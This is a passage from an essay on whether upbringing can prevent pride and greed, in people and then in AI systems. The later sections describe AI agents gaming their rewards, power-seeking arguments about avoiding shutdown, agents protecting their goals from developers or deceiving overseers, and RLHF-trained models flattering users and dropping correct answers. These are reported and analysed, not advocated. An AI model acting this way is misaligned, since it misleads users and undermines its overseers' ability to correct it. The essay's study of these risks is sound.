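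The result for 15-year-olds is striking because most of them still live with their parents. Byrnes expects homes to affect children a good deal while they live there, and doubts only that the effect lasts. The result calls for caution, partly because the teenagers answered different questions from the adults, such as whether they were really special. A few may have boasted, and others may have played down their opinion of themselves to be polite.

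Chinese studies had similar results. Luo, Cai and Song (2014), in *A Behavioral Genetic Study of Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Dimensions of Narcissism*, tested 304 pairs of twins from Beijing. Genes explained 23% of the differences in grandiosity (an inflated view of oneself) and 35% of the differences in entitlement (thinking one deserves more than others). The two traits had almost entirely separate causes, so a person can have an inflated self-view without feeling entitled. *Narcissism predicts impulsive buying* estimated that genes explain 47% of the differences in narcissism, individual experiences 53%, and the shared home none.

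This makes it less likely that parents can prevent pride, but it doesn't show that pride is fixed at birth, since about half of the differences between people come from something other than genes. Back and colleagues suggest looking at friends, romantic partners and repeated boosts in status at work. Such influences would fit Byrnes's view that desires follow whatever people find rewarding now.

Greed has received less attention. *Is being a cheapskate genetic?*, a blog post, quotes a study of 1,110 pairs of South Korean twins aged 12 to 25. Genes explained 28% of the differences in miserliness and individual experiences explained 72%, while growing up in the same family had a negligible effect. But miserliness is unwillingness to spend, which describes the woman with the locked cupboard of tins better than the man who wants a bigger car than his neighbour's. For materialism, *Material values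 are largely in the family* (Giddens, Schermer and Vernon, 2009) points to the family. If larger studies confirm that the home shapes materialism, parents would have more influence over greed than over pride, which would fit the earlier suggestion that greed is easier to prevent.

### Upbringings that the studies leave out

Byrnes infers that parents usually have little or no lasting effect on adult personality, because adopted children mostly don't grow up to resemble the other children in the house. They would if having warm, angry or divorced parents had a strong effect. Stewart-Williams's *Fifty Years of Twin Studies* summarises a broader analysis of 2,748 publications, which also found that the childhood home has surprisingly little effect on how people turn out.

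One objection is that parents don't treat their children alike. A mother who calls her daughter the clever one and her son the kind one may influence both, but her influence counts towards E because it makes them more different. Byrnes answers with a 2000 review by Eric Turkheimer and Mary Waldron of measured differences in how parents, teachers and friends treat siblings. None of these differences clearly predicted how the siblings differed.

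*Nature vs nurture parenting scores a win* covers newer evidence on the other side, from research by the psychologist Jasmin Wertz. She and her colleagues compared identical twins in Britain with each other, so genes couldn't explain the differences. The twin who had received more affection from their mother during childhood was slightly more agreeable and conscientious at 18. Wertz's team didn't measure pride, though hubristic pride tends to go with low agreeableness. Mothers may have been warmer towards the twin who was already easier to live with.

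More fundamentally, twin and adoption studies can compare only upbringings that people already give. If every family in a town cheers for winners, cheering cannot explain why some of the town's children are prouder than others, even if it makes all of them proud. If every family stopped, all the children might become less proud while the correlations between twins stayed the same. Similarly, height is highly heritable, but people in many countries grew taller during the twentieth century as they ate better and had fewer childhood illnesses.

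Byrnes accepts this limit. He says his rule holds only for fairly common middle-class ways of raising children, not for severe neglect, grinding poverty or new cultural trends. It also doesn't cover exceptionally skilled parents. He finds it plausible that a child adopted by David Burns, a famous cognitive therapist, would learn to manage emotions unusually well for life. Twin studies couldn't detect the effect of such a father, or of a tutor like Emile's, because almost nobody has one.

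He is still doubtful about pride, because he thinks parents make the most difference by introducing children to things they might otherwise never try. His example is Churubusco, a tiny town in Indiana. Few people would think of living there, but someone who grew up there might well return. Vanity, by contrast, is an obvious thing to try. He says adults have had about 200,000 hours to find out whether it suits them, and will have kept it if they liked it. This is plausible, but whether vanity suits someone depends on how other people respond to it. A community could make it unpleasant even if two parents can't.

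### Parents who think their child is special

In *Origins of Narcissism in Children* (2015), Eddie Brummelman and colleagues directly tested parental overvaluation, the belief that one's child is more special and deserving than others. They followed 565 Dutch children, aged 7 to 11 at the start, and questioned them and their parents four times, six months apart. *Climbing up or falling down*, a later study that used the same questionnaires, gives sample statements. Parents rated "My child is more special than other children", and children rated "I am a very special person".

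In *The Apple of Daddy's Eye*, children whose parents overvalued them became more narcissistic over time. Parents' warmth predicted self-esteem, meaning satisfaction with oneself, but overvaluation didn't. This is some of the best evidence for prevention, because it suggests that parents can give a child love and confidence without teaching her to feel superior.

But parents also pass on genes, and Brummelman and colleagues have found that parents who overvalue their children tend to be narcissistic themselves. A narcissistic father might think his son is wonderful because the boy is his, while the boy becomes narcissistic because of inherited genes. The researchers accounted for how narcissistic each child already was, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because an inherited trait can take years to show.

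Studies of how much parents and children resemble each other don't remove this doubt. Sadri and Yates (2026), in *Maternal narcissism during childhood and adolescent narcissism*, cite two. Among 486 college students and their parents, narcissism correlated at 0.30 between mothers and daughters and 0.20 between fathers and sons. Among 519 families with children aged 9 to 11, it correlated at 0.20 between mothers and children and 0.16 between fathers and children. A child gets half of her genes from each parent, so if narcissism is 50% heritable and parents influence it in no other way, the expected correlation is about half of 0.50, or 0.25. Some of the observed correlations are above 0.25 and some are below, so genes alone could account for them.

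Later work on overvaluation has mostly left the genetic question open. *The Apple of Daddy's Eye* found that overvaluation links narcissism in fathers with narcissism in their children, as both explanations predict. In *Narcissistic traits in young people*, participants who remembered their parents overvaluing them were more grandiose, but their grandiosity may have shaped what they remembered. A twin study, *Why does perceived parenting in adolescence predict maladaptive personality* (2025), found that some of the same genes may influence both how teenagers see their parents' behaviour and what personality problems they have as adults. The study didn't look at overvaluation specifically.

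Brummelman's finding could still be right, even though Back and colleagues found almost no effect of the shared home. A correlation of 0.1 between overvaluation and narcissism would explain only 0.1², or 1%, of the differences in narcissism between children, which a twin study could easily miss. Parents may also overvalue one child and not another. A better test would be to measure how highly parents regard each of two identical twins and check whether the favourite becomes prouder. It would be better still to teach randomly chosen parents to avoid inflated praise and compare their children with others a few years later. Without such evidence, Brummelman's study supports a small effect of upbringing at most.

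### Insulting the meat

Some societies discourage pride far more thoroughly than any parents could. The anthropologist Richard Lee lived with the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari Desert in southern Africa. In *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (1969), he describes buying an enormous ox for a Christmas feast. People kept telling him it was a bag of bones and everyone would go hungry. The ox turned out to be covered in fat, and they ate it with great pleasure.

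A man named Tomazo explained that his people treat their own hunters the same way. When a young man kills a lot of meat, he begins to see himself as a chief and everyone else as his inferiors, so they call his meat worthless to "cool his heart and make him gentle". Successful hunters learn to play down their own kills. A hunter who has killed something large may come home quietly, wait to be asked how it went, and say that he saw nothing worth mentioning.

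This is an observer's account of one people rather than an experiment, but it shows how much conduct can vary. Yet Tomazo assumes that success will make a young man proud unless others step in, and they have to do so again after each good hunt.

Christopher Boehm, another anthropologist, thought the same was true of hunter-gatherers in general. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), he surveyed descriptions of dozens of small societies without strong leaders to see how people responded when someone became domineering. They criticised or mocked him, ignored his orders, moved away from him, and in extreme cases killed him. Boehm concluded that the wish to dominate remains in such societies, but that people stay equal because nobody wants to be dominated and the rest of the group joins together to restrain anyone who tries.

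Boehm's reading is convincing about the few men who had to be driven out or killed, but less clearly right about everyone else. In the worked example of a girl learning to boast, boasting becomes attractive when more than half her boasts win admiration. Parents can't control how often that happens at school. But the !Kung lived in small camps where everyone could hear everyone else, and all of them ridiculed boasting, so it may almost never have won admiration. Some hunters may then have hardly wanted to boast. If so, the community had largely kept the desire from forming, which a family can't do. These hunters could still have enjoyed imagining that others were secretly impressed.

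### Children of the kibbutz

The kibbutz, a type of commune, is a better test of greed because its founders set out to raise people who wouldn't care about private property. Jewish settlers in Palestine established the first one around 1910. Members owned nearly everything together and received roughly equal shares however much they worked. In many kibbutzim, children lived and slept in a children's house and visited their parents for a few hours a day. These children are better evidence than the founders, whose own lack of greed proves little because they had chosen this life.

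Melford Spiro spent most of a year in one kibbutz in 1951 and described its children in *Children of the Kibbutz* (1958). The youngest grabbed toys and insisted that things were theirs, although the adults around them owned very little. Older children cared much less about owning things. The kibbutz hadn't prevented possessiveness, which appeared without anyone teaching it, but training seems to have weakened it later.

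Ariella Shapira and Millard Madsen compared kibbutz children with city children in a 1969 experiment. Four children sat at the corners of a board, each holding a string tied to a pen in the middle, and they could draw a line through a circle only if they worked together. When the whole group won prizes together, children from both places cooperated. The experimenters then gave a prize to any child whose own circle the pen crossed. City children tended to pull against each other, so hardly anyone won anything, while kibbutz children more often took turns. This supports the view that upbringing matters. But the kibbutz children had grown up together almost like siblings, which gave them reasons to be fair regardless of how greedy they were.

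A later experiment with adults suggests that those ties mattered. In 2006, Bradley Ruffle and Richard Sosis reported on a game in which two anonymous players each asked for part of a shared sum of money. If their requests exceeded the sum, both got nothing. Otherwise, whatever they left grew by half, and they split it. Kibbutz members left more for partners from a kibbutz than for partners from a city, with whom they were no more cooperative than city people were. Since nobody could find out who had asked for what, the members' restraint towards each other was probably sincere. But kibbutz life seems to have taught them to share with their own group without making them less greedy in general.

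### The new Soviet person

The Soviet Union tried to change human motives on a much larger scale. Its leaders hoped that collective property and education would produce people who put society first. But the experiment was badly confounded, because the state also used pride and greed to raise output. When the miner Alexei Stakhanov cut many times his quota of coal in one shift in 1935, the government made him a national hero, and workers who imitated him could get medals, higher pay and better flats. A believer in prevention could therefore fairly say that the Soviet Union never tried it.

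Soviet schools did have some success. In a study reported in 1967, the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner asked Soviet and American twelve-year-olds how they would respond to about 30 imagined temptations, such as a chance to cheat in a test. Each child answered some questions after being told that only the researchers would see the answers, some after being told that parents would, and some after being told that classmates would. Soviet children were less willing to misbehave under all three conditions. Expecting classmates to see the answers made Soviet children less willing to misbehave and American children more willing.

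This shows how far a society can change what children's friends approve of. Soviet teachers made groups of pupils responsible for each other's behaviour, so a child who cheated let down his friends. But children in both countries adjusted their answers to their audience, as Byrnes's theory predicts, which suggests that the schools had redirected the desire for approval rather than removed it. The evidence is also limited to what the children said they would do.

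In 1990, near the end of the Soviet period, the economists Robert Shiller, Maxim Boycko and Vladimir Korobov looked for lasting effects of socialism on greed. They interviewed several hundred people by telephone in Moscow and New York, asking, for example, whether it is fair for flower sellers to raise their prices on a holiday, when more people want flowers. Muscovites and New Yorkers gave broadly similar answers, and had similar views about whether people need material incentives to work hard. Seventy years of socialist education had apparently not given Muscovites very different ideas about money. However, opinions about prices aren't the same as greed, and by 1990 many Muscovites had lost faith in the official teaching.

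### What came back when the rules changed

The test of return is whether a desire comes back when the training against it stops. From the 1970s, many !Kung settled in one place and acquired goats and money. John Yellen, an archaeologist who had worked in the area for years, described the changes that followed in *The Transformation of the Kalahari !Kung* (1990). Families built their huts further apart, with the doors no longer facing each other, and put up fences. Some filled locked trunks with cloth and beads while still saying that people ought to share. Greed, or at least hoarding, had come back within a generation. Earlier !Kung had moved camp often and had to carry everything they owned, so they may always have wanted things but had nowhere to keep them.

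Most kibbutzim also gave up equal sharing and began to pay members according to their work. Ran Abramitzky, in *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018), traces the change to the debt crisis of the 1980s. Richer kibbutzim were more likely to keep full equality. Those that changed had risked losing the members with the best prospects elsewhere. Some of the people who wanted higher pay had grown up in children's houses, so a collective childhood hadn't removed their interest in their own income, although they may have feared poverty more than they wanted wealth.

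The effects of an upbringing can also outlast the system that provided it. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in 2007 that, years after German reunification, people who had lived in communist East Germany still wanted more state support for citizens than West Germans did. The difference was shrinking, and they estimated that it would take one or two generations to disappear. The study measured political opinions, which may last longer than desires because people give up little by holding them.

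The variation in these studies is therefore better evidence that upbringing affects how people behave than that it affects what they want. !Kung hunters disparaged their own kills, and kibbutz children took turns in a game that nobody won when city children pulled the pen away from each other. But no society in these studies clearly lacks pride or greed, and within one society, which ordinary home people grow up in seems to make almost no difference to how much they want admiration.

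Greed looks more like a desire that rules had restrained than one that upbringing had prevented, because it came back among the !Kung and in many kibbutzim once people could keep more for themselves, often within one lifetime. There is less evidence about pride, because Yellen and Abramitzky recorded property and pay, and a man who has started to lock his trunk may still be embarrassed to boast about what is in it.

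## Where an AI system's desires could come from

The !Kung could make boasting unpleasant, and the kibbutz could limit what its children owned, but neither could change what a newborn finds rewarding. The developer of an AI system writes its reward function and can leave out any reward for being admired. If Byrnes is right about where pride comes from, this seems to remove the main obstacle to prevention. But the reward function isn't the only thing that shapes what an AI system does, so something like pride or greed could still form.

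People disagree about whether AI systems want anything in the way humans do. The test here is the same as for the girl with the certificate. A system has a desire if it finds another way to the same result when somebody blocks the first way.

Suppose a company's AI agent runs sales forecasts every night and keeps reserving forty computers when ten would do. It may be imitating people, who often ask for more than they need. Its training may have rewarded fast forecasts without penalizing the cost of extra computers. Or it may have worked out that spare computers help if something goes wrong. The company needs to know which explanation is right because each requires a different remedy.

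### Imitating people who want things

Pretraining text is full of people who brag, envy each other or hoard money. To predict what a vain man will say next, a model has to learn how vain people talk, but it doesn't need the innate reward that made him vain.

Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, argues that an AI system's training matters more than the machinery it runs on. In the discussion that followed, Byrnes imagined a system that learns only to predict a video feed and also receives an internal signal meaning "I am hungry". He expects it to ignore the signal, because its own hunger doesn't help it predict the next frame. It would still learn to predict when the people on screen will say they are hungry.

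Viteri thought prediction might give a system a desire of its own, such as a preference for surroundings that are easy to predict, if the system could also act. Byrnes answered with a made-up set of training texts that all begin with A. In 99.9% of them, B and ten random characters come next. In the rest, a long run of Cs follows. A model that preferred predictable text would write C, because it could then predict everything after it. Byrnes is confident that a trained model would write B 99.9% of the time, since training scores it only on matching the texts it sees. Viteri replied that he had a different kind of training in mind. Byrnes still seems to be right about ordinary pretraining, and a model picks up a repertoire of other people's desires there.

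Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that learning to imitate people gives a model their desires. In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that an AI imitating a drunk person does not become drunk. They mean that a model can imitate kindness without being kind, and by the same argument it could imitate greed without being greedy.

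The company has to pay for forty computers whether the agent is greedy or only playing an ambitious employee. But it matters how firmly the conduct is fixed. If the agent is only playing a character, it should book fewer computers once its instructions and examples suggest a thriftier one. The remedy for imitation is therefore to change the text the model learns from, which researchers have begun to test, or to fine-tune it on examples of the character it should play. If later training rewards the greedy conduct, changing the character may no longer be enough.

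### Rewards that teach the wrong want

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices his robot following the rules. He expects the robot to want him to notice, and to deceive him when deception works better, rather than to become proud of following the rules.

Byrnes argues that the difference lies in what triggers the reward. The button responds to conduct that he sees, while Human Approval Reward also responds to thoughts that nobody else knows about. Almost all reward functions in the research literature work like the button. If Byrnes is right, a developer can easily leave out the reward that produces pride, but doing so also leaves out much of what makes people behave well in private.

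A reward can also measure the wrong thing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) mentions an agent that earned more reward the fewer unwatered tomatoes it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Correcting the reward would fix this, and the company could do the same by subtracting from its agent's reward for each computer.

Correcting the reward isn't always enough. Thorstad also describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When it had plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. The reward for opening chests was sound, but collecting keys had come just before it so often that the agent pursued keys for their own sake, much as a miser pursues money. This is probably the closest of these examples to greed. The remedy is to vary the training, for instance by including rooms with far more keys than chests.

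Thorstad thinks large language models are much less likely to make such mistakes because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It said it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model knew the right answer, but knowing it may not prevent a bad desire, since many greedy people can explain what is wrong with greed. An answer to a question is also weak evidence of what a model would do during a long task in which it is trying to raise a score.

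### Greedy conduct without greed

An AI system could also hoard computers without imitating anyone or having learned to value them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted", because a system can usually achieve more of its goal, whatever it is, if it keeps running and has more resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with different goals converge on the same means of achieving them.

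Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. An invented example shows how the counting works. An agent can let itself be switched off and stay off forever, or it can enter a room with four spots, move freely among them, and settle in any one. Each of these five possible endings has a different reward. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will go to the ending with the highest reward and stay there.

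Suppose an agent can end up either switched off or at one of four spots in a room, and each of these five endings has a different reward. There are 120 ways to assign the rewards. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 24 of them, and a spot in the room gets it in the other 96. So in 80% of the arrangements, the agent does best to avoid being switched off, even though none of them rewards survival itself.

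Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it, roughly, as the best average reward an agent could get from its current position, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each ending's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose among n endings can expect n/(n + 1). That is 1/2 for the agent that someone has switched off, which has one ending, and 4/5 for the agent in the room, which has four. They apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man, where avoiding the ghosts is usually still best even if some other reward replaces the game's usual score, because death leads to one final screen while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open.

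The theorem applies only to worlds with a finite number of states, to agents that always act optimally, and to choices where the side with more options contains a copy of what the other side offers. "Most" means that every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't choose rewards at random. They conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a chapter that extends the theory to learned policies.

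Thorstad objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that how an agent would act if its rewards were rearranged tells us little about how it will act with the rewards it has.

He also argues that the same counting leads to an implausible conclusion. Suppose a developer replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has sixteen states and the room has four, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 80% of arrangements. By this reasoning, developers could make dangerous agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. The natural reply is that a sensible agent would regard one kind of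 sheep-counting as much like another, but then the number of states doesn't show what the agent will value, and the argument about being switched off fails too.

This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. It is weaker against Omohundro's simpler point, because more computers would help an agent that has forecasts to finish. Byrnes would also say that an AI system may lack Thorstad's scruples about banks. He expects an agent without Approval Reward to choose whatever best brings about the future it prefers, "not just as a tie-breaker on the margin, but as the main event".

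So a lot depends on how much, if at all, the agent cares about anything that competes with its task. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence is more likely to predict what agents do if they have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. That makes sense if the agent's scruples are weak. Thirty spare computers would help the forecasting agent very little, so even a slight concern for the company's money should stop it from taking them. The same concern might not stop it from taking control of everything it might ever need, if it had the chance.

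Suppose an AI agent hoards computers only to be sure it can run its forecasts. If the company guaranteed it ten whenever it needed them, it would have less reason to book forty, just as a full larder can calm someone who hoards tins for fear of hunger. Penalising large bookings might stop only the bookings, since the agent could try to secure computers in another way, perhaps by running its forecasts hours early and blocking everyone else. Making the agent care about the company's costs as well as its forecasts would be a more thorough remedy.

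Means-end reasoning could also make a bad desire hard to remove. Byrnes points out that an agent that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep wanting that until someone finds a cure. People usually accept that their goals will change, which he attributes to Approval Reward. An AI system without Approval Reward might try to protect its goals from its developers. If so, preventing bad desires matters more for such a system than for a child.

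### Raising an AI like a child

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, want developers to teach values from the start. They say developers now build a model's abilities first and add values afterwards, as a thin layer that users can easily bypass. They propose rewriting the pretraining text as the experience of a single "I". The model would get *Moby-Dick* through an account by someone who is sitting down to read it. It would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who cares about the woods. Simple definitions of honesty would come early, then historical cases of corruption, and later hard dilemmas in journalism and medicine.

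Aydin and colleagues hope that one persistent "I" would tie a model's skills to its values, so that nobody could remove the values and keep the skills. They report no experiments. Existing models would have to rewrite the training text, because there is far too much of it for people to rewrite. Developers would have to choose the values early, and the finished model might adapt less easily to new jobs. Aydin and colleagues reply that a model anyone can turn to any purpose is hardly safe either.

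The details of the text would matter a lot. In one of their sample passages, the grandfather says that people will be kind to you if you are kind to them, and the "I" agrees. This gives a selfish reason for kindness, which no longer applies when nobody can return the favour, just as Ann's reason for helping Ben no longer applied at their last harvest. A passage in which a child notices that her brother has stopped crying would teach a different lesson, that kindness is worthwhile because it helps the other person.

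Yudkowsky and Soares reject the comparison with children, arguing that a child's response to kindness or scolding depends on drives already in the human brain, so the same treatment would affect an AI system differently. They cite the Soviet attempt to remake people, though this is weak evidence because the state also rewarded ambition. They also mention that ChatGPT seems to encourage mentally unwell people in their delusions, but a model that had learned to please its users would do that too, so its rewards could be the cause.

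Aydin and colleagues reasonably answer that a language model trained on human writing doesn't need a child's drives to predict how a well-brought-up child would behave. They say it makes no practical difference whether the result is a real person or a stable simulation of one. If Anyone Builds It uses the example of the drunk to challenge this answer, particularly the assumption that the simulation would be stable. We have little reason to be confident either way until someone trains such a model and tries to corrupt it.

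In his discussion with Viteri, Byrnes raised a different problem, which is that a system learns nothing from its surroundings until somebody specifies how to turn what happens into a score. He imagined a chess program that moves around a loving family's house until it finds a chess set, then plays against itself for ten years. It lives with the same family as a child would, but learns only which chess positions are good. Children mostly play with other children because they want to, and Byrnes thinks this desire comes from a drive in the brain.

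Viteri accepted that a programmer has to build something in, but thought it could be fairly little, such as how the system acts, observes and learns to predict. Part of their disagreement is about words, since Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture and Byrnes counts the reward function as nature, as it is in people. Either label works because the developer chooses both. The chess program shows that some rules don't make a system learn kindness from being around kind people, so the substantive question is whether a simple rule, such as predicting what comes next, would be enough.

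Viteri also expects capable minds to develop similar values. He suggests that octopuses would have to cooperate on a huge scale before they could invent AI like ours, and that they would have reasonably human values by then. But as Hume noticed, cooperation among equals need not help anyone too weak to retaliate. Viteri himself thinks AI systems may become able to destroy people before pressure to cooperate has made them wise.

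### Shard theory

Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, an account of values that gives early experience a larger role. The podcast AXRP (2023) described it as a way of looking for what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who finds it rewarding to see a friend smile. As in Byrnes's account, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. She now wants her friend's company rather than activity in her reward centre, and might well refuse a drug that produced that activity.

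In shard theory, reward shapes what a system values but need not become its goal. Turner's own theorem concerns agents that pursue their reward function perfectly, so it is less informative about real systems if shard theory describes them.

Early experience matters because a system's existing values affect what it tries next, and therefore what it gets rewarded for. A model that already avoids cheating may never discover that cheating is rewarded. But training can involve an enormous number of attempts. If a model cheats once in 10,000 tries and makes a million tries, it will cheat about 100 times, and each reward will strengthen the tendency to cheat. To prevent this, good early values would have to make cheating extremely rare, or the developer would have to catch it when it happens.

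*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, claims the theory makes predictions about both AI models and humans. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks it gets humans wrong. He calls it a relatively blank-slate theory, because Turner and Pope say that a few crude innate rewards shape a brain whose circuits mostly start out random. Miller replies that political, religious and moral values are all partly heritable, as narcissism is. He adds that genes often explain more of the differences between people as they grow up, citing estimates for intelligence of about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. If experience steadily took over from a simple starting point, one might expect genes to explain less with age.

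Heritability alone doesn't refute shard theory, because genes could influence values without specifying them. Skill at mathematics is heritable too, though presumably no gene encodes algebra. Genes could affect how fast someone learns, how strongly certain rewards register or how brain regions first connect. People also choose surroundings that suit them as they get older, which could increase the effect of genetic differences. But Miller can fairly reply that these genetic effects on learning, reward and brain wiring may shape values more than Turner and Pope allow.

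His criticism applies less directly to language models, which have no genes and normally start pretraining with random weights, but it does make people a less reassuring precedent. If human kindness depends on many inherited mechanisms, giving an AI system a few simple rewards and the equivalent of a good childhood might not reproduce it.

### Language models and brain-like systems

These writers are not all discussing the same kind of AI. Byrnes is mainly worried about a hypothetical brain-like system that would learn chiefly from rewards for its own thoughts and actions and would keep learning after its release. The chess program is a warning about such systems. They would have no Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately included it, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do that. If their desires followed present rewards, as he thinks people's do, the effects of a kind upbringing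 might also fade after release.

Byrnes is much less sure about language models, which he doesn't expect to develop into human-level general intelligence. He grants that today's models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, because they imitate people who have it. Pessimists call that behaviour fake or brittle and expect it to break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether they are right. Aydin and colleagues' proposal also concerns language models. Omohundro's argument could apply to any system that plans well enough, while Turner and colleagues' proof strictly covers only ideal agents.

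Since language models learn from both human text and rewards, both kinds of argument apply to them. A model that has had only a little reward training probably gets most of its apparent motives from the people it imitates. The more its developers train it by reward, the more it matters what they reward, and whether they can tell good work from work that only looks good.

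## What happens when AI systems are trained on approval

Developers often train models on people's judgements of which answers are good, and people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks good. This training rewards answers for being liked, which makes it the closest thing in current practice to raising a child on praise. It doesn't give the model Byrnes's Approval Reward, which also responds to private thoughts.

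### How preferences become a reward

Suppose a man shows an AI assistant a dull short story he wrote and asks whether to send it to a magazine. The assistant writes one answer calling the story wonderful and another pointing out that the opening drags and suggesting cuts. A rater picks the answer she prefers, and she and others do the same for many thousands of pairs.

Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score, and a standard formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

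P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean an even chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Finally, reinforcement learning changes the original model so that its answers score higher. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because without it the model may end up producing strange text that the reward model scores highly. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze how this process, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects flattery. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(score ÷ penalty weight), then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

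In this invented example, raters prefer the flattering answer 55% of the time. The gap between the two scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.20/0.1), which is about 7.4. A model that flattered half the time before training will flatter about 88% of the time afterwards.

Training has turned a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. The result depends partly on the starting point, and a model that flattered only 1% of the time before training would rise to just 7%. If raters preferred the honest answer 55% of the time, the same training would reduce flattery from 50% to 12%. The penalty weight also matters. Starting from 50%, the model would flatter 55% of the time with a weight of 1, exactly as often as raters prefer flattery, and 98% of the time with a weight of 0.05.

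Training on the approval of raters who dislike obvious flattery can still produce the subtle kind. Suppose 90% of a model's flattering answers are subtle and beat an honest answer 60% of the time, while the other 10% are gushing and win only 1% of the time. Flattering answers then score below honest ones on average, so very light training would reduce flattery a little. But with a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of subtle flattery over honesty by about 58 and nearly eliminates the gushing answers. The model ends up flattering more often and more skilfully, much as a child whose friends tease her for boasting may learn to boast more gracefully.

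### Whether real scores favour agreement

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful the answers were. Shapira and colleagues suggest this may be because raters like answers that seem supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they share the user's mistake.

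Shapira and colleagues tested whether this preference carries over into reward models. They collected factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then had publicly available reward models score them. The agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, while the corrections scored higher on most questions.

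Researchers also had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one that scored highest. On questions where the scores already favoured agreeing with the user's mistake, choosing from more replies made the selected reply more likely to agree. On the other questions, it made the selected reply more truthful. So optimising for approval exaggerates whatever the raters lean towards, which is not always flattery.

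If that is right, a developer can correct the score. In the worked example, subtracting 0.20 from every flattering answer would cancel the raters' bias exactly. But flattery is hard to recognise. Shapira and colleagues warn that people often imply their opinions rather than state them, and that a model trained against an unreliable detector may exploit the detector's mistakes.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

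In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. This is a company's early diagnosis of its own mistake. It doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because the update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations.

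Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update anyway because its other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, explain why such feedback is tempting. Ratings of single answers are plentiful and easy to collect, while the consequences of advice come late and are hard to trace. The man with the dull story can press thumbs-up tonight, but when the magazine rejects him two months later, that information never reaches the training process. Anderson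 and colleagues also cite research in which sycophantic models made people more dependent on the models and less inclined to act for the good of others.

### How easily models give way

Another way to measure sycophancy is to tell a model it is wrong and see whether it changes its answer. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, gave six models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, and asked which were genuine. A simulated user then disagreed with every answer, right or wrong. The models abandoned a correct answer in 13% to 27.5% of trials, depending on the model. Merely asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers.

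Jittham's figures don't fit together well. On average the models abandoned a correct answer in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1%, which should have lowered their accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but Jittham reports a fall of only 6.3 points compared with asking once. Giving way was also sometimes reasonable, because people can barely tell these fake reviews from real ones and the models were right only about 60% of the time to begin with. Developers have since replaced the models tested, which included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study is therefore better evidence that models of that generation gave way under pressure than of how often today's models do.

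### Training models to win an audience

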